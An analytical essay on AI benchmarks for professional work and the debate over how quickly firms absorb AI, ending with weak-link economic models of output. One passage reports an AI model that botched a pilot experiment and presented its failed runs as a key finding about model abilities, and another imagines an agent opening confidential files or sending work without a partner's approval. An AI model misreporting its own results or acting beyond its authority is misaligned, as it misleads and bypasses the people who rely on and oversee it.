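When the index came out, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of projects. In its analysis of the launch results, Scale AI says Manus earned $1,720. That is about 1.2% of the projects' total value of roughly $144,000, so the projects it completed must have been cheaper than average.

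Eight months later, scores were much higher. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Decoder gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%. The Center had also improved the software that lets the models use tools, so better models may not account for the whole increase. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later and might well score higher.

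Scale AI found that 45.6% of the early failed submissions fell below a professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with videos that broke off, missing source files or empty folders. Errors of the second kind are not failures of professional judgement, and one good software update may be enough to fix them, whereas poor-quality work will take more improvement.

The index is a poor test of narrow AGI because it combines so many domains. An agent could be an excellent web developer and still score badly overall because it can't edit video or model a building in 3D. Using freelance work also makes the projects easier in one respect, because a client can hand a project to a stranger only if the brief and files contain most of what the stranger needs.

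### Tests for law, finance and consulting

APEX, a test from the company Mercor, covers four jobs: investment bank associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm, and primary care doctor. Each task in its extended version consists of a request, the documents needed to answer it, and a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. Mercor keeps 100 tasks for each job secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. A rubric makes marking more consistent than asking an expert for an overall impression. But an answer can contain most of the listed items and still be useless, for example if it misses the one the client needed.

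AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, requires the AI to find the information it needs. Its tasks are part of projects that would last several weeks, and the information is spread across thousands of files, including emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria, but it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met half of the criteria.

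The 3% result may be less bad than it sounds. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an 84% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 3% of the time (0.84^20 ≈ 0.03). The same model could therefore score 84% or 3%, depending on whether the tester gives partial credit. The value of partly correct work to a firm depends mostly on how long it takes to find and fix the mistakes, which neither score measures.

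In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its domains by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks already don't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 domains where they expect the best AI to matter most, including law, finance, chip design and software engineering. It leaves out government and real estate. Choosing domains this way is reasonable for tracking the best models, but a high score on GDPx would be weak evidence of how well a model can do most jobs.

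GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx overall but did badly at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found a milder version of the same pattern in slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a model for one domain could easily pick the wrong one from the overall score.

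### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch's staff grade AI by hand on tasks from the staff's regular work, using the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to AI.

In the November 2026 round, Hong tested six models, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The index therefore did not reflect a difference that was large for Epoch's purposes. In the October round, their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%, so Anthropic's model seems to have improved a great deal between rounds and OpenAI's hardly at all.

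Epoch also compared the models with a lower standard, the work of a contractor. Two Claude models met this standard when analysing a data centre. The difference between contractor and employee resembles METR's distinction between people new to a project and people who know it well.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Hong and colleagues report that in October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and anyone who read only its conclusions might have believed them. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, crammed so much into one chart that it was hard to read. In November, models given research tasks recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify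 the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for firms that hope to save time by using AI to review AI-generated work.

However, Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered, so results such as "no task passed" will always make AI look somewhat worse than it is. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. In an earlier experiment, when Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task he gave it.

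Epoch would have rejected or sent back any of the failed work if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues expect AI to have a much larger economic effect as it does more tasks well enough for its work to be accepted, because people will then hand those tasks over to it, as Epoch has partly done with its charts.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

In most of these tests, the AI receives a clear request, the files it needs and permission to do the work. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harder Than the Task* that these tests leave out much of what makes work in a firm hard. They use "technical task difficulty" to mean how hard a task is when the goal, the information and the authority to act are all in place, and "organisational task difficulty" to mean the difficulty that arises when someone has to find these things, reconcile them or get them from other people.

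Their main example is a human resources employee who, after a merger, has to work out when some colleagues' length of service began. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, the company's benefits administrator and people who have already left. Some of these sources may contradict each other, and some information may be confidential. Because the deadline is close, it also matters whom the employee asks first.

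Technical and organisational difficulty can vary independently. An engineering problem with a complete specification may be technically very hard but organisationally easy. Designing a clinical trial for a new drug is hard in both ways.

Barres and colleagues divided the organisational conditions of work into six dimensions and counted how many of 522 prominent benchmarks are described as including each one. The lease examples here are only illustrations.

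| Dimension | An example from the law firm | Benchmarks that claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | The lease can't go out until a colleague finishes the tax advice | 19 |
| Information structure | The current version is in someone else's inbox | 66 |
| Authority structure | Only a partner may sign | 27 |
| Temporal structure | The landlord will answer questions only until Friday | 34 |
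| Incentive structure | The other side's lawyer wants different terms | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | The client changes her mind halfway through | 45 |

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) claim any of the six, and about half of those claim just one. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index claim none, because in both the agent works alone with the materials it is given. The share of benchmarks claiming at least one has risen from 1 of the 49 (2%) published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 (33%) published in 2026.

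Even the benchmarks that include these conditions tend to simplify them. They usually represent authority as a written policy, a request for confirmation or a decision by a named manager. Only four of the 522 require knowledge that colleagues hold. OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test, is unusual in having a simulated manager who announces spending limits and exceptions to them.

The researchers took the benchmarks for these counts from two industry indices, from papers that leading conferences had singled out, and from the documents that AI companies publish with new models. They had Claude Opus 5.5 read each benchmark's paper and quote it for every dimension it found. This makes the positive findings fairly easy to check, but it also means that the count misses conditions in a benchmark's tasks that the paper doesn't describe.

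Barres and Barton work for Mercor, which sells evaluations, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that existing tests leave something out. Their co-authors, Foss and Nielsen, are at Copenhagen Business School. Some of the study's evidence softens its main claim. When the researchers deliberately collected 523 benchmarks about organisations or games, 77% were described as testing at least one of the study's dimensions. Researchers do build such tests, but AI companies seldom advertise them.

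A more important limitation is that the study only counts tests. It shows that few people have measured how well AI copes with organisational difficulty, not that AI copes badly. An agent with access to every inbox in the firm might find the missing lease faster than any junior lawyer. It might also open a confidential file while searching, or send the lease out without the partner's approval. Barres and colleagues would count either as poor conduct, even if the lease itself was perfect.

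There is some direct evidence that AI agents do worse when someone else has to carry out part of the task. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test that Barres helped to create, researchers compared agents that could fix a problem alone with agents that had to guide a customer, simulated by another AI model, through part of it. Agents succeeded substantially less often when the customer was involved. This is a small version of the experiment in which a law firm keeps the same agent and changes the organisation around it, but it isn't clear how well simulated customers stand in for people.

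Real-world trials are less controlled. AISI cites Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a vending machine business and failed to make a profit. The trial shows that such failures happen, but it had no comparison group and used a model that is now old, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are today.

A high score on GDPval or APEX is good evidence that an AI can do a task once someone has given it the information and permission it needs, but weak evidence of how it would perform inside a firm, where it might have to get both for itself.

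### Does AI software engineering meet the definition?

To count as narrow AGI, an AI must do most of a competent professional's work, reliably, with ordinary supervision and at a reasonable cost. Software engineering is the fairest domain in which to apply this definition because it has the most tests. On current evidence, AI can probably do most short, well-specified programming tasks reliably, but it isn't yet reliable enough on long, open-ended projects. Nobody has properly measured how much of the whole job it can do, how much supervision it needs or its full cost.

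Agents can attempt almost any programming task that comes with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. The best evidence for this is METR's trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. But none of these tests estimates how much of engineers' working time such tasks take up, and few include work with other people. Among the 19 prominent benchmarks in which the AI's task depends on other activities, Barres et al. found only two that involved colleagues in an organisation.

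**Reliability.** Sobel (2026), in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved 71% of 26 difficult coding tasks at the first attempt, compared with 53% for Fable 5.1, largely because it failed mid-run far less often. Sobel's employer, Snorkel AI, sells data and tests to AI developers. With only 26 tasks, a few lucky results would noticeably change the figure. The tasks are harder than most of what an engineer does in a day, so Fable 5.2 should do better than 71% on routine work, at least when the marking is automated.

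These figures have no human success rate to compare them with. METR's human times leave out the people who failed, so a 50% horizon doesn't show that the AI is less reliable than a person on the same tasks. The evidence is clearer on longer projects. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but still thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit that summary before METR approved it. Both judgements also use a higher standard than the definition does, because few competent engineers could run a frontier research project either.

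None of these tests measures how much time people spend supervising an agent compared with a human engineer. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it focused on the wrong measures of success. A manager who expected such mistakes would want to check the work before it was finished, which could take longer than reading the final code.

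**Cost.** Test results often include the price of running a model, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. But in the lease example, nearly all the cost was the checker's time, which a test doesn't measure if it ends when the agent hands in its work.

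## The argument over how fast organisations can adapt

After an AI agent finishes a task, a firm still has to check the work, approve it and put it to use. People who follow AI closely disagree about how long firms will take to reorganise for this, with estimates ranging from a year or two to several decades. Some think that blaming slow firms is mostly an excuse for AI that isn't good enough.

### Amodei's two exponentials

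Dario Amodei expects a short delay between advances in AI and their adoption. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that AI's capability was growing exponentially and that its spread through the economy was also exponential, but some way behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

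Amodei attributes the delay mostly to routine tasks. A developer working alone can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, straight away. A large company has to put it through legal review, check it for security and compliance, and give everyone access. Its leaders have to see why they should spend, say, $50 million on it. Then they have to explain this to managers two levels down and decide how 3,000 developers will start. After that, someone has to change security permissions and rewrite the old software that checks code before release. The model can do the rewriting, but only once somebody tells it to. He says big companies are adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months later than start-ups.

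He supports this with Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Growing tenfold in a year means doubling about every 3.6 months. This is good evidence of fast adoption, but customers can buy a lot of AI before it changes what they produce, and Anthropic may have taken some of that revenue from competitors.

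Amodei's spending plans are better evidence of what he believes. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic would have to reserve the computers to support it a year or two ahead. He said that if he did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore buys less. He thought AI as able as "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be one or two years away, but that the trillions in revenue could take another one to five years. Because he sells AI, he has good reason to play down this delay, so his planning around it suggests that he takes it seriously.

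Amodei attributes only part of the delay to customers. He said that models were not yet reliable enough at computer use, and that this was one of the things blocking deployment. He also estimated that coding models were speeding up work overall by only 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, although some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code themselves. Slow procurement can hardly explain such a small gain at the company that makes the tool. By October, METR was estimating that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. That is a different measure from Amodei's, but it fits his prediction that the speedup would snowball.

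### Patel's comparison with hiring

Patel told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He had already argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is missing capabilities. He mainly argues that an AI should be easier to bring into a company than a person. It can read all of the company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they learn. Hiring a person is risky, but an employer that has vetted one copy of a model can hire as many more as it likes. Yet firms hire people all the time despite the difficulty, and Patel puts total wages worldwide at over $50 trillion.

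The wage bill is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it pays for physical work that no language model could do. The comparison with hiring is more useful, and the law firm provides a case where it holds. Suppose a landlord always gives way on service charges if someone telephones him, and nobody at the firm has written this down. An agent could read every email at the firm without finding it out. A new junior lawyer wouldn't know it either, but would pick it up within a few months by listening to colleagues, whereas the agent might never do so. Unwritten information therefore supports Patel's argument, because the firm treats the two newcomers alike but only the junior can be expected to learn it.

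Patel has spent years trying to build AI tools for text-only jobs, such as finding the best clips in a transcript, with no legal department or committee to hold him back. He says the models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" and that he can't coach them to do better, so he still pays people to do the work.

The authority to sign advice is harder to fit into his comparison, because neither the agent nor the junior has it and law firms hire juniors anyway. The need for a partner's signature can explain why the firm sends out no more leases than before, since work from ten extra juniors would have had to wait for the same partner. But only obstacles that apply to AI and not to people can explain why a firm would choose a junior over an equally good agent. For example, a client's contract might forbid sending documents to an outside AI company, or the firm's insurer might refuse to cover advice that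 no lawyer had read. A junior can also qualify and eventually sign, whereas the agent can't, however good it becomes, unless the rules change.

Most of the obstacles on Amodei's list have to be overcome only once. After a firm has finished its legal and security reviews, it can run a thousand copies of the agent as easily as one. Such obstacles could explain a delay of months, or perhaps a year or two, but they don't explain well why firms that have had the agent for years still prefer people.

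Patel and Amodei disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepts that diffusion causes a slight slowdown, and Amodei told him, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." Their disagreement is about how much it matters that models can't learn a job over months as people do. Amodei thinks models may not need to, because they can read so much at once. He pointed out that users of coding agents rarely complain that the agent hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that coding is a special case, because the codebase contains most of what a newcomer has to learn. If he is right, software is the domain where AI should need the least help from the organisation, and progress there is a poor guide to how quickly AI will be useful elsewhere.

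### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. They divide the route from research to economic effect into stages that run at different speeds. The table follows the version in Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same name.

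| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding towards the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
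| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Adaptation here means roughly the same thing as absorption. Faster invention does little to speed up adaptation, because people still have to learn new habits and organisations still have to agree on new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as an example of how badly adaptation can go. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of the delay are obvious.

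Narayanan and Kapoor also think people mistake access for use, a point they put as "deployment is not diffusion". A study of American adults in August 2024 found that 40% used generative AI, but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, adds that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

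But the example of the thinking models also counts against them. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it added a switch that chose the right model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without anyone having to change a habit or a law. At least some of the delay was due to an awkward product, which the developer could fix with an update.

The slow stages also apply only to people trying to do useful work inside an organisation. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), point out that an attacker who uses AI doesn't have to go through organisational adoption. Defenders usually do, so a hospital may have to get approval and find staff before it can fix weaknesses that an attacker's agent found overnight. AI could therefore create more security work than organisations can handle long before it helps most of them.

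It is hard to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. They call their thesis "almost tautological" and write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it, because they predict slow effects whether or not capability advances quickly. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. They also plan to track when agents cross the ability thresholds they consider necessary for large effects in particular domains, and accept that each crossing would make their thesis harder to defend. If an agent crossed the threshold for reviewing leases, and a year later law firms were completing twice as many reviews with few changes to how they worked, that would be good evidence against the thesis.

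### From hospitals to software

Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the blog Second Thoughts, quotes their claim that in such fields "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation", largely because nobody can foresee all the conditions in which a system will be used. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

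This is an odd example of slow organisations, because the hospitals had adopted the tool and it didn't work. A test had overstated what AI could do, which gives other hospitals a good reason to be slow with the next tool. In safety-critical fields, it is hard to tell whether AI has had a small effect because organisations are slow or because its abilities were overstated, since past overstatement makes organisations cautious.

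The safety argument applies to only some software. A mistake in the program that runs an insulin pump can kill someone, so its makers have to be as careful as a hospital. But if a shopping website breaks, its developers can usually restore the previous version within minutes. Most software also faces little regulation, and developers can try out an agent on their own. If danger and regulation were the main causes of delay, AI should have transformed low-risk, lightly regulated software first, and quickly.

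Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, accept that software has few regulatory barriers and give a different reason for the delay. They describe an engineer's work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". An engineer decides what to build, considering users, the market and the organisation's priorities, then designs and writes the program, and finally tests it, fits it into existing systems and answers for it if it fails. They think AI has already shrunk the middle layer about as much as it will, and that the outer layers will not shrink much however capable AI becomes.

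Some of their evidence predates the AI boom. A 2019 paper they cite reviewed earlier studies and found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. They also cite Demirer and colleagues' finding that agents increase the amount of code far more than the number of releases. These findings make it plausible that something other than writing code now holds back software development, but they don't show that this will remain true when the models improve.

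Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to think it will. The first is that current AI is too unreliable for a company to ship important code that nobody has tested or understood. This is a limit on capability, so better models might remove it, although Narayanan and Kapoor say elsewhere in the essay that capability limits are not why the outer layers have resisted AI. The second is that society can choose to keep people accountable through law, policy and shared norms, even if AI no longer needs them. That is partly a recommendation, and firms might not follow it, because a company whose competitors released unread code every day without disasters would be under strong pressure to do the same.

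They have a better answer for the "decide" layer. Once every company can leave a certain decision to AI, that decision gives none of them an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. There are plenty of these because software keeps getting more complex. This could keep engineers employed indefinitely, but employment is a poor measure of how well companies absorb AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect cheaper programming to lead to a lot more software and perhaps to more engineers. If so, companies would have absorbed AI successfully without replacing anyone.

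*Lab vs. Life* raises two objections to the comparison with earlier technologies. First, factories had to reorganise around new machines, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to the job as it already exists. Second, if established firms are slow, faster ones may take their customers, so an industry could change faster than any of its older members. The second objection is more plausible in software, where a start-up can sell to the whole world in its first week, than in law, where it needs licensed lawyers and clients who trust it. New firms in both fields still need time to win customers, so competition limits the delay but doesn't remove it.

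### Capability overhang

Ethan Mollick, who judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by his own standard, told his business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, "We could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption". People often call the gap between what existing AI can do and what it is used for a "capability overhang".

Mollick, in *The Twilight of the Chatbots* (2026), indicates how large he thinks the overhang is. He reports Epoch's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours at a cost of $251, built a software package that would have taken engineers 2 to 17 weeks. He also describes a study of OpenAI's own staff, a quarter of whom run at least four agents at once every week. OpenAI's legal and human resources departments took up agents at nearly the same rate as its technical staff. Few law firms work this way, though they could buy the same kind of agent.

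The OpenAI study shows that people outside software can adopt agents quickly when their employer encourages it. It doesn't show what they produced with the agents, so it leaves open how much an ordinary firm is missing. Mollick's ten years of "disruption" could also include plenty of failed projects.

A proper test of the overhang argument would have a firm use one model for several years and measure whether output kept rising as people learned to work with it. A long rise would mean the model had plenty of unused ability, while a plateau after a few months would mean the firm had already found most of what the model could do for it. Rapid progress discourages this experiment, as it does the longer experiments on reorganising firms. Mollick points out that companies writing AI plans before the winter of 2025 were planning for a system that could do a couple of hours' work with many errors.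 A few months later, a single prompt could produce sixteen hours' work or more. A manager who expects another such jump has a decent reason to put off reorganising, so fast progress may add to the overhang.

Much of an overhang may also be worthless to a particular firm. If the law firm's longest job for an agent takes a lawyer three hours, much of the capability of an agent that can work for a week will go unused. The firm loses nothing by this unless it can find longer jobs that clients will pay for.

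### Constant and widening lags

Mollick concludes that institutions move at the speed of people or committees and that, while AI improves exponentially, "the gap only widens". Whether he is right depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose an agent can reliably do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every 6 months. One hypothetical firm always assigns the agent tasks of the length it could handle 18 months earlier. A second firm starts by assigning one-hour tasks, the longest the agent can reliably do, but the length of the tasks it assigns doubles only every 12 months.

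| Time from the start | What the agent can do | What the first firm uses | What the second firm uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 8 hours | 1 hour | 2.8 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 6 years | 4,096 hours | 512 hours | 64 hours |

The first firm always uses one eighth of what the agent can do, because capability doubles three times in 18 months and 2³ = 8. For the second firm, after *t* months,

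capability ÷ use = 2^(*t*/6) ÷ 2^(*t*/12) = 2^(*t*/12)

This ratio is 8 after three years and 64 after six. The second firm's lag in time also grows, from 18 months after three years to 36 months after six, so only this firm is falling further behind.

But after three years, both firms use 8 hours out of 64 and are 18 months behind. Even an accurate survey at that point would not show whether a firm's lag was steady or widening, so a second survey would be needed.

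The first firm also seems to be falling behind if the gap is measured by subtraction. Its unused capability grows from 7 hours to 56 and then to 3,584, although its lag never exceeds 18 months. Measured this way, Mollick's gap widens for every firm that is behind at all, so it is weak evidence that institutions can't keep up.

Amodei's account fits the case of the first firm. Anthropic's revenue doubled about every 3.6 months, and METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024. On those measures, use has kept pace with capability, though the comparison is rough because revenue reflects adoption more than absorption. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is closer to the case of the second firm, since they expect capability to outpace people and institutions, which will change at their usual speed. Neither side has yet made the repeated measurements needed to tell which account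 is right.

### Predictions that have come due

Another way to judge these views is by their supporters' predictions. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

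In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the 90% prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. It had not come true everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor report that when Snap, the company behind Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, its chief executive said AI was generating 65% of its new code. This was thirteen months after the prediction, and Snap is a technology company with a reason to report a high figure. Amodei had not limited his prediction to the leading companies, so it was too early for programming in general.

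Amodei now calls the share of code written by AI "a very weak criterion". He describes a series of milestones that people tend to confuse. AI first writes 90% of the code, then all of it. It then does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing features and writing memos, and later all the tasks they do today. Even then, he says, engineers could move on to new work, and a 90% fall in demand for them is a later milestone. He thinks AI is passing these milestones very fast, but anyone who read his prediction about 90% of code as a prediction of a 90% fall in demand for engineers would have been badly misled.

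*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, concludes that Amodei had earlier been too aggressive about progress in coding, "or at least on coding diffusion". The qualification matters because a prediction about how much code AI writes can fail either because the models aren't good enough or because companies are slow to use them, and it's impossible to tell which from the percentage of AI-written code alone.

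Amodei's next prediction, in January 2026, was that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. That window closes in January 2027. Public evidence in early December doesn't show that the prediction has come true, partly because no test measures how much of the whole job AI can do. In February 2026 he gave Patel a looser estimate of one or two years for end-to-end coding. Suleyman said the same month that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027.

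Narayanan and Kapoor have made fewer predictions that can be checked yet. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said "pretty much like the world in 2025", which is too vague to score. They also discuss *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecaster's record can't prove much, but it is a reason not to infer social effects directly from capability.

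### Forecasts of capability and impact

Some newer forecasts cover AI's capabilities and their effects separately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who answer precise questions every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and impact. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

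The panel's forecasts of capability already look slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents estimated the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median estimate was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by most of the amount that experts expected by the end of the year.

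The same experts were much more cautious about AGI. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. Their definition required an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. An AI that mastered only software engineering would not count, so a distant date for AGI is compatible with narrow AGI arriving much earlier.

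The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that economists expect economic growth to stay close to its past trend, even though they think AI will probably become much more capable by 2030. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance that progress by 2030 would be closest to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI can complete coding tasks that take people five days and manage complex business roles. They gave another 14% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive.

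Slow diffusion was one reason the economists gave for expecting modest growth. Some pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, and others that human labour would remain a bottleneck in many sectors. But they also cited trade wars, ageing populations and shortages of chips and energy, which have little to do with how quickly organisations adapt. Modest growth would therefore not confirm that organisations were slow to absorb AI.

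Even when asked to assume rapid progress, the median economist predicted annual growth of only 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for 2050 without that assumption. The economists were very unsure, with 80% ranges for 2050 running from 1% to 7%. The AI experts were about as confident about capability as the economists, giving the two scenarios a combined probability of 62%, compared with the economists' 61%.

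Part of the moderate scenario may already have arrived. Epoch's result for Opus 4.7 suggests that by mid-2026, about four years before the scenario's date, AI could build at least one program that would have taken people well over five days. One program doesn't show that AI can do this kind of work in general, and the scenario also includes robots that can navigate people's homes. But if the coding part has come early, software should be one of the first places to show whether the economists are right to expect such small effects.

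## Economic models of why output lags behind capability

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists expected modest growth even when told to assume rapid progress in AI. Several economic models can produce this result, some without any organisation being slow to adapt. If those models are right, small effects on output don't show that firms are failing to adapt.

### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components. It exploded because one kind, rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on cases like this, where a mistake at any step can ruin the product. He gives each worker a quality *q*, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's step on average. The qualities multiply:

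share of full value = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Suppose a lease review has ten steps and lawyers do each with a quality of 0.95. The finished review has 0.95^10, or 60%, of its full value. If AI does one step perfectly, this rises only to 63%. If AI does nine perfectly, it rises to 95%. Perfecting the last step then adds five percentage points, compared with three for the first step AI perfected, so good work on the remaining human step becomes more valuable as AI improves the others.

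Kremer assumes that quantity can't make up for quality. Two mediocre chefs, for example, can't replace a good one. AI partly breaks this assumption, since an agent can attempt the same job many times at little cost. If it succeeds half the time and automatic tests catch every failure, four independent attempts have a 94% chance of including a success. But attempts are often far from independent. GPT-5, for example, repeatedly failed the same METR tasks. And without automatic tests, someone has to read all four attempts, so repeated attempts help mainly in software and other work that can be checked automatically.

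In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (2008), the economist Charles Jones uses a more flexible formula. He treats output as a kind of average of how well a firm does each thing, with extra weight on whatever it does worst. He gives the example of a sock factory, which needs thread, knitting machines, electricity, export licences and buyers. Instructions for making socks are little use to a factory that can't import the machines.

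For a software team with two equally important steps, coding (*C*) and review (*R*), the formula is

*Y* = (½*C*^ρ + ½*R*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each step's performance to the power ρ, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/ρ to reverse the first operation. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily more of one step can make up for less of the other. It is the same for all values of *C* and *R*, so economists call this a constant-elasticity formula. When the elasticity is below 1, each step is a weak link that limits the whole.

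If ρ is −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula becomes the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/*C* + 1/*R*). Suppose coding and review both start at 1, so output is 1. If coding improves tenfold and review stays at 1, output rises to 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or 1.82. Doubling coding to 20 raises output only to 1.90, and no further improvement in coding can take it past 2. Doubling review instead, with coding still at 10, would raise output to 3.33.

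These results depend heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Kind of average | Output when coding improves tenfold | Limit however good coding gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ρ = 1) | Ordinary mean | 5.5 | None |
| 1 (ρ = 0) | Geometric mean | 3.16 | None |
| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | Harmonic mean | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.2 (ρ = −4) | Close to the minimum | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0 (ρ → −∞) | Minimum | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic mean is easiest to understand in terms of time. If a feature takes five hours to code and five to review, making coding ten times faster cuts the total from 10 hours to 5.5, a 1.82-fold speedup. Even if coding took no time, the five hours of review would limit the speedup to twofold.

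But the team gets this gain only if its members can move between the steps. Suppose one person codes, another reviews, and neither can do the other's job. Faster coding then produces more unreviewed code but no extra features, so output stays at 1 (bottom row of the table). If the coder learns to review and spends most of the day on it, output rises to 1.82. The elasticity therefore depends partly on the organisation. A team that fails to get from 1 to 1.82 has an absorption problem. Getting past 2 requires faster review, from AI or from a better way of reviewing.

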